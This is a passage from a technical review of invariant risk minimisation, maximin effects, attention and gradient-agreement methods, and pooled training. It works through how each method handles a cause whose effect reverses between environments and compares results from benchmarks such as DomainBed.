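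The pooled weights have the lower average risk in new environments as long as fewer than 30% of those environments are reversed. If half the training environments are reversed, the pooled weight on x2 is also zero, so the two methods agree. Choraria and colleagues expect pooled training to beat IRM when every input is a cause, and think invariance is needed when the data also contain effects of the label or other shortcuts.

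### Why more data does not help

When a cause reverses its effect between environments, the equations for the shared weights become inconsistent, meaning that no values satisfy all of them. The estimator also becomes inconsistent in the statistical sense, meaning that it fails to approach the true value as data accumulate.

No shared weights are correct in both kinds of environment, because one kind requires b = 1 and the other requires b = −1. IRM's weaker equations can be solved jointly, but only by weights that don't use x2.

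More data from the same environments would not correct the pooled estimate. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015) note in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* that pooled estimation is generally consistent for the pooled coefficients, which are the ones that work best on average. In the example with ten environments, a million cases from each would produce a very precise estimate of 0.8, which is not the effect of x2 in any environment. An analyst who looked only at the narrow margin of error might conclude that the effect was well established. Adding environments would not help either, because the estimate would then approach the average effect across all environments. IRM's estimate of the weight on x2 approaches zero, which is also wrong in every environment.

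### Several causes with changing effects

Choraria and colleagues generalise the result to any number of causes. In their model, the causes are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. One cause has the same weight in every environment, and each of the others has a weight drawn at random from a set of at least two values. They conclude in Lemma 1 that IRM keeps only the cause with the fixed weight.

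The lemma assumes that in at least one training environment all the varying weights are zero. The proof first gives the fixed cause its true weight, since this lowers the risk without a penalty. In that environment, the condition requires the squares of the remaining weights to sum to zero, so each must be zero.

The running example does not meet this assumption, because c is never 0, but with one reversing cause the subtraction still gives the same result. Choraria and colleagues' synthetic test does meet it, with ten stable causes and ten others whose effects are on in two environments and off in two.

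The assumption matters when there are several reversing causes and few environments, because IRM can then keep a reversing cause with a weight that is wrong in every environment. Suppose that y has three reversing causes besides x1, and that there are three training environments. In each environment, a different one of the three lowers y by one unit, and the other two raise it by one unit. IRM then gives each reversing cause a weight of 1/3. Its training risk is 3.67, against 4 for a model that uses x1 alone. But in a new environment where all three causes lower y, its risk rises to 6.33, while the risk of the x1 model stays at 4. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same problem with shortcuts, where unstable features can add up to a stable one.

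### The maximin effect

Statisticians studied shared weights for changing effects several years before IRM. Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider data in which the regression coefficients differ between groups, and look for a single set that performs acceptably in all of them. They measure performance by explained variance, which is how much a model reduces the mean squared error compared with always predicting 0. (They assume that the label has a mean of 0.) The maximin effect is the coefficient vector β that explains the most variance in the group where it explains least:

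maximise over β: min_e { E[(Y^e)²] − E[(Y^e − X^e·β)²] }.

In the running example, weights of (1, b) explain a variance of 1 + 2bc − b². With b = 0, this is 1 in every environment. Any other b brings it below 1 either where c is +1 or where c is −1. The maximin effect is therefore (1, 0), which is also IRM's answer, even though the maximin effect is not defined in terms of causes or invariance.

Each environment's true coefficients can be plotted as a point. The convex hull of these points is the set of all their weighted averages, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the maximin effect is the point of the hull nearest the origin, using a measure of distance that accounts for any correlation between the inputs. In the example, the hull is the line segment from (1, −1) to (1, 1), so the maximin effect is (1, 0).

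The proof is short when the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. In an environment with true coefficients b, weights β then explain 2β·b − β·β of the variance. Let p be the point of the hull nearest the origin. Every b in the hull satisfies b·p ≥ p·p, since otherwise moving from p towards b would bring us closer to the origin. The weights p therefore explain at least p·p in every environment. No weights can explain more than p·p in all of them. Explained variance is linear in b, and p is a weighted average of the environments' coefficients, so any weights explain at most as much in their worst environment as they would if the true coefficients were p, which is at most p·p.

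If the hull contains the origin, the maximin effect is zero, and no fixed weights are guaranteed to explain anything. This would happen in the running example if x2 were the only input. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat a maximin effect of zero as a warning that ordinary regression may mislead, because its predictions could correlate positively with the truth in some groups and negatively in others.

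Their example has two independent inputs. One has a fixed coefficient of 1, and the other has a coefficient η that varies uniformly between −4 and 6. Pooling gives the varying input its average coefficient, 1, while the maximin effect gives it 0. The variance explained by the pooled weights is 2η, which averages 2 but ranges from −8 to 12, while the maximin weights always explain 1. When η is negative, which is 40% of its range, the pooled model does worse than always predicting 0. When η is below −1, the pooled model's predictions are negatively correlated with the outcome.

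Meinshausen and Bühlmann also tried the method on exchange rates. They took ten years of minute-by-minute prices for twelve financial futures and used the last five minutes of returns on all twelve, 60 inputs, to forecast the next minute's change in the euro-dollar rate. They trained on the first two thirds of the data. Ordinary least squares fitted the start of the training period very well, but its fit then worsened, and it did much worse on the test period, even with more than half a million observations for its 60 coefficients. For the maximin estimate, they split the training period into three consecutive blocks of equal length. The maximin estimate's accuracy was steadier over time, and its test performance was similar to its training performance.

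In another test, they predicted how volatile a company's shares would be in the year after it filed its annual report, using the frequencies of up to 4.3 million words and word pairs as inputs. The maximin estimates explained about as much variance on average as standard methods, and the variance explained differed less between random groups of reports. These results suggest that a method can guard against the worst group with little loss in average performance, but they don't show that any particular input's effect had reversed.

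Genetic data come closer to showing a reversal. *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data* (Guo, 2020) analysed the growth of yeast colonies in different media. Some genetic variants had a significant effect in one medium but no significant maximin effect across the media, which happens when a variant's effect in other media is opposite or close to zero. The gene KRE33, by contrast, appeared to have a stable effect.

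Guo explains that an input whose coefficient has the same sign in every environment always has a non-zero maximin effect, while an input whose coefficient changes sign generally has no significant effect. Exceptions occur when the effects of other inputs change at the same time. With coefficients of (1, 2) in one environment and (3, −1) in another, the maximin effect is about (1.6, 1.1), so the second input keeps a substantial weight even though its coefficient changes sign.

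### When an effect changes size but not sign

IRM and the maximin effect give the same result for a cause that reverses, but different results for a cause that is only stronger in some environments than in others. Suppose c is 0.5 in half the environments and 1.5 in the rest, so that raising x2 raises y in all of them.

| Method | Weight on x2 | Risk where c = 0.5 | Risk where c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
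| IRM | 0 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Maximin effect | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Pooled training | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

IRM still drops x2 because the two values of c differ. The maximin effect keeps the part of the effect that is present everywhere. Its risk is lower than IRM's in both training environments and in any new environment where c is above 0.25.

The difference is geometric. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the IRM condition becomes v·(v − b) = 0 for the true coefficients b of every environment. With two environments, the lowest-risk solution is the point nearest the origin on the whole line through their coefficients. (With more environments, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.) The maximin effect must lie on the segment between the two environments' coefficients. If these are (1, 0.5) and (1, 1.5), the line passes through (1, 0), but the segment stops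 at (1, 0.5).

IRM therefore protects against values of c far outside the training data, such as −1 or −100. Arjovsky and colleagues count this as a strength. They argue that methods based on the worst training environment work for new environments that fall between the old ones, while invariance allows a model to extrapolate beyond them. This protection is valuable when the changing input is a shortcut whose relationship to the label could change in any way in a new environment. For a cause whose effect has only varied between 0.5 and 1.5, it sacrifices a lot of predictive accuracy. The maximin effect has the opposite weakness. It treats x3, an effect of the label, like any other input and keeps it if it helps in the worst training environment.

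The weight on x2 also depends on how one defines the worst case. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) compares three criteria: mean squared error, explained variance, and regret, which is the excess error over the best model for that environment. When c is +1 or −1, all three give x2 a weight of 0. When c is 0.5 or 1.5, explained variance gives 0.5, and the other two give 1, as pooled training does.

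Freni and colleagues point out that the noisiest environment can dominate the worst mean squared error, even if no model could do better there. Regret avoids this by subtracting the unavoidable noise. But both criteria are very sensitive to an unusual environment. Adding one with c = 5 moves the weight on x2 from 1 to 2.75 under either criterion, while the maximin effect stays at 0.5.

A rare reversal changes the maximin effect as much as a common one. One environment with c = −1 among a thousand with c = +1 brings the weight on x2 to zero, although pooled training would give it 0.998. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention the compromise of protecting only against a set of coefficients that covers, say, 95% of cases.

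All these guarantees hold only for a range of environments. Freni and colleagues show that, if the input distribution and the amount of noise stay the same, the worst-case training risk also bounds the risk in new environments whose rule is a weighted average of the training rules. Training on c = 0.5 and c = 1.5 therefore covers c = 1.2, but not a reversal that first appears in a new environment.

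### When nobody can know the sign

Dropping x2 reduces accuracy only relative to a model that has the right sign. If developers can't find out the sign in a new environment, they may have to plan for either. With a weight of b on x2, the worst-case risk is (1 + |b|)² + 1. This is lowest at b = 0, so IRM's solution also minimizes the worst-case risk.

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) extends this beyond linear models. Suppose the distribution of the label given some chosen inputs is the same in every environment, while anything else may change. The paper proves that predicting the average label given those inputs then has the lowest worst-case squared error of any continuous prediction rule. The running example meets this condition if x2 is distributed symmetrically around 0. Then x2 and −x2 have the same distribution, so y has the same distribution given x1 whichever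 sign c takes, and predicting x1 gives the lowest worst-case error.

But the theorem defines the set of possible environments by the inputs we choose. If all the variables are normally distributed, y has the same distribution in every environment even when we condition on nothing. If we then choose no inputs, "always predict 0" is optimal in the worst case over a wider set of environments, in which the effect of x1 may change too. Worst-case optimality therefore justifies dropping an input only if we also have reason to think that the environments in the set could occur.

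Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give conditions under which an invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk over a set of environments that does not depend on the chosen inputs. However, they assume that the environment never acts directly on the label. This excludes a reversing cause, where the environment determines how x2 affects y.

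Developers who don't know the sign in a given environment may still know how often it reverses. If the share of reversed environments is q, the best weight on average is 1 − 2q, with an average risk of 2 − (1 − 2q)². This is lower than the risk of dropping x2, which is 2, unless q is one half. So dropping x2 makes sense if both signs are equally likely, or if a failure in one environment would do so much harm that the average is irrelevant. It is harder to justify when reversals are rare and errors do little harm.

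### When the data include a moderator

The sign may also be knowable, because something in the world determines it. In the review example, the subject of the review determines whether "unpredictable" is praise. Suppose that a variable m records the subject, with a value of +1 for films and −1 for cars. The equation becomes

y = x1 + m·x2 + noise,

which is the same in every environment. A model with x1 and the product m·x2 as its inputs can use weights of (1, 1) everywhere and has a risk of 1. Those weights satisfy the IRM constraint, and pooled training finds them too. Adding m to a linear model as a separate input would not help, because m has no effect on y by itself. The model needs the product, or enough flexibility to construct it.

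Whether a cause reverses its effect therefore depends on which variables someone has measured. Lopez-Paz illustrates the general point with an example from physics. An object's length depends on the observer's motion, but the space-time interval, a particular combination of distance and time, is the same for every observer. Physicists reached an invariant law by changing the variables they used to describe the world. Similarly, the effect of x2 varies, but the effect of m·x2 does not. Lopez-Paz also cites the philosopher James Woodward, who argues that a claim of invariance is incomplete until it specifies the changes under which the relationship holds.

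On this view, a reversal is a clue that something is missing. Lopez-Paz cites the physicist Pierre Curie's principle that an asymmetry in the effects must already be present in the causes. An unexpected asymmetry therefore means either that the list of causes omits a factor or that a change everyone thought harmless actually mattered. A developer who sees x2 reverse can respond to the first possibility by looking for m, and to the second by no longer requiring one rule for both kinds of environment.

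An unrecorded moderator does not always cause a reversal between environments. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) works out when invariance survives the omission of a cause. If the omitted variable does not also influence the recorded causes, invariance holds as long as the environments do not change its distribution. For example, if every website has 90% film reviews and 10% car reviews, independently of the words used, the average effect of "unpredictable" is 0.8 on every site. The effect changes between sites only if the mixture does. If the omitted variable also influences the recorded causes, the results also require that its effect on the label add to theirs. A moderator does not meet this condition because it multiplies another cause's effect.

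Borriero and colleagues use data on signalling molecules in cells to illustrate the importance of measurement. They looked for the causes of two molecules, P38 and Erk, across two experimental conditions. Three others, Jnk, PKC and Akt, together passed the invariance test. When the researchers treated Jnk as unobserved, PKC and Akt passed only a modified test, which allows for a hidden common cause and needs additional variables to separate its influence.

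The moderator argument is trivial if m can be any variable. A developer could use the environment's name as m and fit a separate sign for each environment. Every relationship would then be invariant by definition, but the model would have no sign for an environment outside the training data. A moderator is useful only if developers can observe it in a new environment before they have labels there.

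### Telling a reversing cause from a reversing shortcut

IRM's constraint depends only on the average label given the features, so it takes no account of whether a feature causes the label. In some cases the data cannot reveal this either. Suppose that all the variables are normally distributed, and replace x2 with an effect of the label called s:

y = x1 + noise with variance 2

s = (c/2)·(y − x1) + noise with variance 1/2

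Here s measures the part of y that x1 does not explain, on a scale that is reversed in some environments. A customer rating would behave like this if 1 were the top score on some websites and the bottom score on others. Like x2 in the running example, s has variance 1 and covariance c with y, and is uncorrelated with x1. Means, variances and covariances determine a normal distribution, so x1, s and y have the same joint distribution as x1, x2 and y in every environment, and no method can distinguish the two cases using these data alone.

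IRM drops the changing input in both cases. Dropping s looks like a success, because the model keeps the true cause and discards a shortcut, as it did with colour in Coloured MNIST, but dropping x2 discards a real cause. In both cases, the risk is 2, and a developer who knew the sign could reduce it to 1. If the aim is only to predict in environments like these, it makes no difference whether the input is a cause.

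It does matter when people act on the inputs. Kühne and colleagues describe an insurer that sets premiums from a car's colour and its number of safety features, both correlated with claims. Customers can lower their premium by changing either one. Installing safety features lowers both the predicted risk and the true risk, but choosing another colour lowers only the predicted risk. An experiment can distinguish the running example from its counterpart in the same way, because changing x2 by hand changes y, but changing s by hand does not.

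Environments can provide similar evidence if c has the same sign in each but other conditions differ. Making x2 more variable leaves its weight at c, whereas adding noise to s shrinks the best weight on s. This difference is hard to see across all environments because c changes both weights. It is easier to see within a group of environments where c is the same, and Choraria and colleagues propose requiring invariance within such groups.

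## Invariance imposed on attention weights and on gradients

IRM evaluates a model by its predictions in each environment. Other researchers impose invariance inside a neural network, either on its attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input counts, or on the gradients that change the network's weights during training. They designed these methods to remove shortcuts, but a cause that reverses its effect can look much like a shortcut.

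### What attention decides

An attention layer takes a weighted average over the parts of an input, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of a photograph. The attention weights are never negative and sum to one. A separate set of value weights determines what each part contributes to the average. Many networks have several attention heads, each with its own weights, that run in parallel and have their results combined.

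Suppose a single head reads x1, x2 and a blank input that is always 0. (The blank lets the head turn down one input without turning up the other.) Its prediction is

α1·v1·x1 + α2·v2·x2,

where α1 and α2 are attention weights and v1 and v2 are value weights. With attention of 1/2 on each input and value weights of 2, the head predicts x1 + x2, which is right where c is +1. Where c is −1, the product α2·v2 has to be −1. Since α2 cannot be negative, v2 must change sign.

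| What differs between environments | Attention on x2 (c = +1, c = −1) | Value weight on x2 (c = +1, c = −1) | Resulting weight on x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2, 1/2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Value weights only | 1/2, 1/2 | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| Attention only, one head | 1/2, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Attention only, two heads | first head: 1/2, 0; second head: 0, 1/2 | first head: 2, 2; second head: −2, −2 | 1, −1 |

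If all environments share both the attention weights and the value weights, the weight on x2 is a single number, and the model has the same problem as any other fixed linear model. If they share only the attention weights, the value weights can still reverse the effect of x2. If only the attention weights vary, a single head can ignore x2 but cannot reverse its effect. Adding a second head with the opposite value weight solves this, provided something in the input indicates which head to use.

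Equal attention therefore means that the model uses the same inputs in every environment, but those inputs can still have different effects. An equal effect also doesn't require equal attention, since attention of 1/4 with a value weight of 4 gives the same result as 1/2 with 2. In a deep network, later layers can also reverse the effect of an attention layer's output.

### Attention that ignores the background

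Attention does not protect a network from shortcuts. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tested this on NICO, a set of photographs labelled by animal and surroundings. For each animal, the training pictures came mostly from a few surroundings, and three of the ten kinds of surroundings appeared only in the test. A standard image network classified 42.6% of the test pictures correctly, and adding an ordinary attention module changed this to 42.5%.

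Their alternative, CaaM, computes two complementary attentions, so that a region with high weight in one has low weight in the other. The first should collect features of the animal and the second features of the background. Training alternates between two steps. One step uses the background features to divide the photographs into groups, choosing the division that makes those features least stable according to the IRM penalty. The other trains the first attention to produce features that a classifier can use in the same way in every group. At test time, the model classifies using only the first attention's features.

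To enforce this, Wang and colleagues give each group t its own linear classifier W_t and minimise

Σ_t loss(W_t) + λ · (1/m) · Σ_t (‖W_t − W̄‖₂ / ‖W_t‖₁)²,

where m is the number of groups and W̄ is the average of the classifiers. The second term measures how far each classifier lies from the average, relative to its own size. W̄ makes the predictions at test time.

This penalty applies to the weights that determine an input's effect, so it can detect a reversal that equal attention would miss. Suppose the features are x1 and x2, and the groups are the environments of the running example. If half of the environments are reversed, the separate classifiers are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their average is (1, 0), which gives x2 zero weight. Each classifier is a distance of 1 from the average and has a size of 2, so the penalty is λ/4.

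If only one group in ten is reversed, however, the average is (1, 0.8). A penalty strong enough to make all the classifiers identical gives the same answer, because the best single classifier for all the groups is the one that pooled training finds. So with these features, the penalty does not remove a cause that rarely reverses. To remove it, the attention would have to exclude x2 from the features. The grouping step might encourage this, since splitting the data by the sign of c would make x2 look like background.

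Wang and colleagues describe a related problem they call over-adjustment. In one division of the data, all the birds in the sky had their wings spread, so training the network to ignore the sky also taught it to ignore wings. They argue that CaaM reduces this problem by repeatedly revising its groups. CaaM's accuracy on NICO was 45.8% with fixed groups based on the human labels and 46.6% with groups it found itself. With the human-labelled groups, IRM reached 41.5%, and an earlier method based on the variance penalty reached 43.0%. On another dataset, 78% of CaaM's attention fell inside a box around the object, compared with 70% for ordinary attention.

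### Scoring an input by removing it

Another way to supervise attention is to measure how much worse the prediction gets without a given input. *Causally-Guided Regularization of Graph Attention Improves Generalizability* (Wu, Markovich and colleagues, 2022) does this for graph neural networks. In one task, the graph links scientific papers by citation, and the network predicts each paper's subject area. Attention determines how much each linked paper counts, while a single matrix of value weights applies to all of them. During training, the method deletes a sample of links and compares the loss with and without each one. It then shifts attention towards the links whose deletion raises the loss most.

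This score measures whether an input improves the prediction, regardless of the direction of its effect. In the running example, if the model has the right sign for x2, deleting x2 raises the risk from 1 to 2 whether c is +1 or −1, so x2 gets the same attention in both cases. If the model instead predicts x1 + x2 everywhere, deleting x2 still raises the risk from 1 to 2 where c is +1, but lowers it from 5 to 2 where c is −1. If attention can vary between environments, it would then fall where c is −1, and the model would learn to ignore x2 there rather than reverse its effect.

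Wu and colleagues compared networks with and without this training on eight datasets, using three types of graph attention and many settings. On average, the training lowered test loss on all eight datasets and raised accuracy on seven. On Cora, a citation network, it reduced the loss of a standard graph attention network from 2.33 to 1.82. It also reduced the weight on some authors' citations of their own work in other fields by 80% to 90%, which makes sense because such citations are little help in identifying a paper's subject.

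The most recent attention study, *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis* (Rašajski, Makantasis and colleagues, 2026), aims to make a network that recognises emotions in faces attend to the same facial regions whoever the person is. It uses a technique from *Causal-Based Supervision of Attention in Graph Neural Network* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) that compares learned attention with random attention. For each face, the network makes one prediction with its learned attention weights and another with random weights, while the rest of the network stays the same. The difference between the two predictions is trained to match the label, so training rewards the learned attention only for what it adds over random attention.

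Together with two other changes to the attention layer, this raised a combined score for three tasks from 0.87 to 0.96 with a general-purpose vision model, and from 1.05 to 1.19 with a model trained on faces. The causal supervision itself had a modest effect. Adding it to a network that already had one of the other changes raised the score by 0.04 and 0.03, while the 95% confidence intervals were about 0.1 or more on either side.

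### Updating a weight only when environments agree

Invariance can also govern how a network learns. Each training step adjusts the weights against their gradients to lower the loss. Pooled training averages the gradients from all environments, which hides any disagreement between them.

*Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has hand-drawn arrows showing the right moves, and the other has handwritten solutions. A reader could solve every puzzle in both books by following these marks, but this would fail in a third book, whereas learning chess would work in all three.

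Their method, the AND-mask, updates a weight only if enough environments agree on the direction. With d environments, the condition for weight j is

|Σ_e sign(g_j^e)| ≥ τ·d,

where g_j^e is the gradient for that weight in environment e, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Weights that meet the condition receive the usual average gradient, and the others receive none. A threshold of 1 requires unanimity, while 0 gives ordinary training.

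In the running example with inputs x1 and x2, the gradients are again 2(a − 1) for the weight on x1 and 2(b − c) for the weight on x2. If both weights start at 0, the first step looks like this:

| | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient where c = +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Gradient where c = −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Do the signs agree? | yes | no |
| New weight, with a step size of 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

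The same thing happens at every later step. The weight on x1 rises towards 1, but the two gradients for x2 have opposite signs whenever b is between −1 and 1. The model therefore never learns to use x2, and training ends at (1, 0), the same solution as IRM.

Pooled training would also leave b at 0 here, because the two gradients cancel. The methods differ when one environment in ten is reversed. The average gradient for x2 is then −1.6, so pooled training moves b towards 0.8, while an AND-mask that requires all signs to agree still leaves it at 0. Nine signs against one give a net agreement of 0.8, so a mask with any threshold τ up to 0.8 allows the update, and b again ends up at 0.8.

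The AND-mask stops updating a weight when its gradient has different signs in different environments, but does not set that weight to zero. If b starts at 0.5, it stays there, with a risk of 1.25 where c is +1 and 3.25 where c is −1. Parascandolo and colleagues got their most robust results by combining the mask with a penalty on large weights. Here, a small penalty applied after the mask would gradually shrink b to zero and so remove x2.

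A cause whose effect varies only in strength gets a nonzero weight. If c is 0.5 or 1.5, depending on the environment, both gradients push b upwards from 0 until it reaches 0.5. Above 0.5 they have opposite signs, so training stops there, at the maximin effect. But gradients with the same sign in every environment do not show that an input is a cause. If the model can also use x3, an effect of the label, the gradient for x3 at the start is −6 in every environment. The first step would therefore move the weight on x3 three times as far as the weight on x1.

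In Parascandolo and colleagues' main experiment, the label depended on which of two intertwined spirals a point belonged to, a rule that networks learn slowly. Another 32 inputs contained an easy shortcut that differed in each training environment and was random in the test data. With 32 training environments, the AND-mask was the only method they tried that reached perfect test accuracy. Under similar conditions, ordinary training did not learn the spirals until it had 1,024 environments.

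They also treated each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as its own environment. When they randomised the labels, an ordinary network memorised them, but a mask with even a low threshold quickly prevented this. With the original labels, networks trained with and without the mask both learned to classify new images. In a third experiment, networks learned to imitate a skilled player on 64 levels of a video game. The best networks trained with the mask imitated the player more closely on new levels than the best trained without it.

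### Softer masks

A strict mask can block too many updates. In *SAND-mask*, Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) call the regions where a weight receives no update "dead zones". If the signs of the gradients were random, a rule requiring ten environments to agree would block a weight 99.8% of the time. Networks can escape these zones because most optimisers have momentum, which continues earlier movements for a while. The AND-mask failed on the spirals without momentum.

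Their SAND-mask multiplies each update by a number between 0 and 1:

max(0, tanh((A − τ)/s)).

Here A is the absolute value of the average sign, and s is the variance of the gradients divided by the square of their mean. The tanh function keeps the result below 1. Updates are larger when the gradients agree in size as well as direction. If x2 has a positive effect in half the environments and a negative effect in the other half, A is 0 and the model still does not learn the effect. If the effect is reversed in one environment in ten and τ is 0.5, the first update to b is about half its normal size.

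| Test | Pooled training | IRM | AND-mask | SAND-mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven image datasets | 66.6% | 65.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| Camera-trap pictures (one of the seven) | 46.1% | 47.6% | 44.6% | 42.9% |
| Spirals | 45.8% | 54.7% | 88.0% | 49.2% |
| Spirals, settings chosen on test data | 94.2% | 89.0% | 97.3% | 91.1% |

On the image datasets, neither mask beat pooled training on average. The AND-mask had a large advantage on the spirals, but much of it disappeared when Shahtalebi and colleagues used test data to choose every method's settings. With this favourable selection, the SAND-mask scored 62.3% on Coloured MNIST, above the AND-mask's 58.6% but below IRM's 67.7%.

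Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*. They had a large model write versions of the same reasoning problem, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science. They then trained a smaller model on all four, multiplying each component of the average gradient by exp(−k·V), where V is the variance of that component across the four subjects. On a reasoning benchmark, the smaller model scored 79.4%, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 73.2% for the best rival method.

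In the running example, this mask slows the learning of a cause whose effect reverses, but does not prevent it. With one environment in ten reversed, the variance of the gradients for x2 is 1.44. At the paper's setting of k = 0.5, the mask multiplies each update to b by 0.49. The variance does not depend on b, so b still moves towards 0.8 at about half speed.

Even the slowing may be weaker in practice. Parascandolo and colleagues noted that optimisers such as Adam rescale the updates to each weight, so a mask works mainly through the components it sets to zero. Cheng and colleagues use a version of Adam, and their mask never reaches zero.

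### Has anyone tested a reversing cause?

None of these studies tested a cause whose effect reverses between environments. Parascandolo and colleagues assume that one mechanism holds in every environment. Cheng and colleagues write the four versions of each problem to have the same logic and attribute any remaining conflict between gradients to superficial features, but a reversing cause would produce the same kind of conflict. Patel's simulated environments all use the same mechanism to generate the label.

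The graph experiments come somewhat closer. In some graphs, linked nodes usually have the same label, while in others their labels often differ, so a neighbour's label can be evidence for or against a given answer. But Wu and colleagues trained a separate network on each graph, so no network had to handle both kinds.

The nearest match is *Why shared attention vectors fail* (Dome, 2026), which studies models of learning that predict several outcomes at once and give each cue one non-negative attention weight for all of them. If more attention to a cue would improve one prediction and worsen another, the two gradients cancel and the weight stays the same, however useful the cue is. In simulations with four cues, shared attention either fell to zero or received almost no net update. When Dome gave each outcome its own attention weights, the model kept useful differences between the cues.

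The same remedy would only partly work for environments. In Dome's models, each outcome also has its own connection weights, which act as value weights and can be negative. If each environment had its own attention but shared the value weights, a single head could still only ignore x2. Developers also know in advance which outcome they want to predict, but may not know which kind of environment a new case comes from.

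## The case for pooling all the data

Pooled training is the default in machine learning, so a method that imposes invariance has to outperform it to be worth using. Pooled training uses every case and every input, including inputs that do not cause the label. In the running example with c fixed at +1 and every variance equal to 1, adding x3, an effect of the label, to x1 and x2 halves the risk. A method that drops x3 gives up this gain to protect against a change that may never happen. Pooled training also needs no record of where each case came from and no penalty weight λ, which Kamath and colleagues knew no principled way to choose.

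In most large comparisons, pooled models have done about as well as the alternatives in new environments. If they had done much worse, these advantages would matter little.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped propose IRM, ran the best-known comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They complained that researchers tested their methods on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. They built a common test, DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine methods, including pooled training and IRM. Each dataset has several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained on all but one environment and measured accuracy on the one left out, then repeated this for each environment. They tried 20 random draws of settings for every method and ran the whole study three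 times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Someone then has to pick one of the 20 networks, and a developer facing a new environment has no labelled data from it to test them on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for picking the network.

| Pick the network with the highest accuracy on | Pooled training | IRM | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| unused cases from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
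| a training environment left out of the fit | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| cases from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat pooled training by more than a point on average under any rule. Pooled training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where the researchers made that comparison. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training pictures).

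Most of IRM's one-point deficit in the first row comes from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and pooled training scored 41.2%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 71.1% and pooled training 71.3%. The rule for picking a network matters a lot on Coloured MNIST, where IRM scored 51.8% under the first rule and 70.2% under the third, while pooled training scored 52.0% and 58.5%. The random draws for IRM included good networks, but picking by accuracy in the training environments missed them.

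The 52% on Coloured MNIST is an average over three hidden environments. When the reversed environment is among the training data, colour barely predicts the label in the pooled data, so the best pooled rule uses the digit's shape and is right 75% of the time in the hidden environment. When the reversed environment is the hidden one, the best pooled rule uses colour and is right 10% of the time. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53.3%, so a score close to 52% could come from two good results and one very bad one.

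Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that, outside Coloured MNIST, the environments change how the pictures look but probably not which label is right for a given picture. They did not conclude that invariance was useless. They argued that each method assumes some kind of invariance that nobody can test in advance, and that pooled training assumes the test data resemble the training data.

### Comparisons since 2020

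Later work has mostly confirmed the result. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compared methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications, and found that most performed about as well as pooled training, although its own method did better on almost every dataset. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, still say that pooled training often outperforms causal methods on realistic benchmarks. They explain that the available environments usually do not reveal which inputs are invariant, and that even when they do, the invariant inputs may predict the label only weakly in the target environment.

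A shortage of environments would explain the first problem. Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a lower limit on the number of training environments a method needs to achieve a small error in a new one, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*. They attribute the disappointing results on DomainBed to having too few training environments. In a dataset with four visual styles, for example, holding one out for testing leaves only three for training.

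*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that the penalties can also do harm, because minimising a penalty together with the training error can raise the training error, which hurts accuracy everywhere. It proposes reducing the penalty only among models that already have the lowest training error. This can help a large network, where many different models fit the training data equally well. In the running example, exactly one pair of weights on x1 and x2 has the lowest pooled risk, so this method would return the pooled model.

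Large pretrained models have raised scores far more than any penalty has. Pooled training of a mid-sized network scored 41.2% on DomainNet in 2020. HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Domainnet* leaderboard lists several methods between 62.5% and 65.5%, all of which start from versions of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions from the web. These methods differ from one another by about three points and from the 2020 result by more than twenty, which suggests that the pretrained model matters more than what developers add to it. CLIP was itself trained by a kind of pooling, on a huge scale and without environment labels.

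These scores are weaker evidence of performance in new environments than they seem. A model trained on the web has probably seen many sketches and cartoons, so a hidden environment of sketches is not new to it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends testing methods on several hidden environments at once, and either without pretraining or with pretraining that uses no labels. The 2026 tests with unusual surrounding objects and mismatched backgrounds also showed that scale has not removed shortcuts.

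### Causal features on sixteen prediction tasks

Even if a model should use causes, methods such as IRM might fail because they are bad at finding them. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by choosing the causes by hand. They used 16 tasks based on tabular data about people, such as predicting income, diabetes, voting or death in hospital, each with its data already divided into environments.

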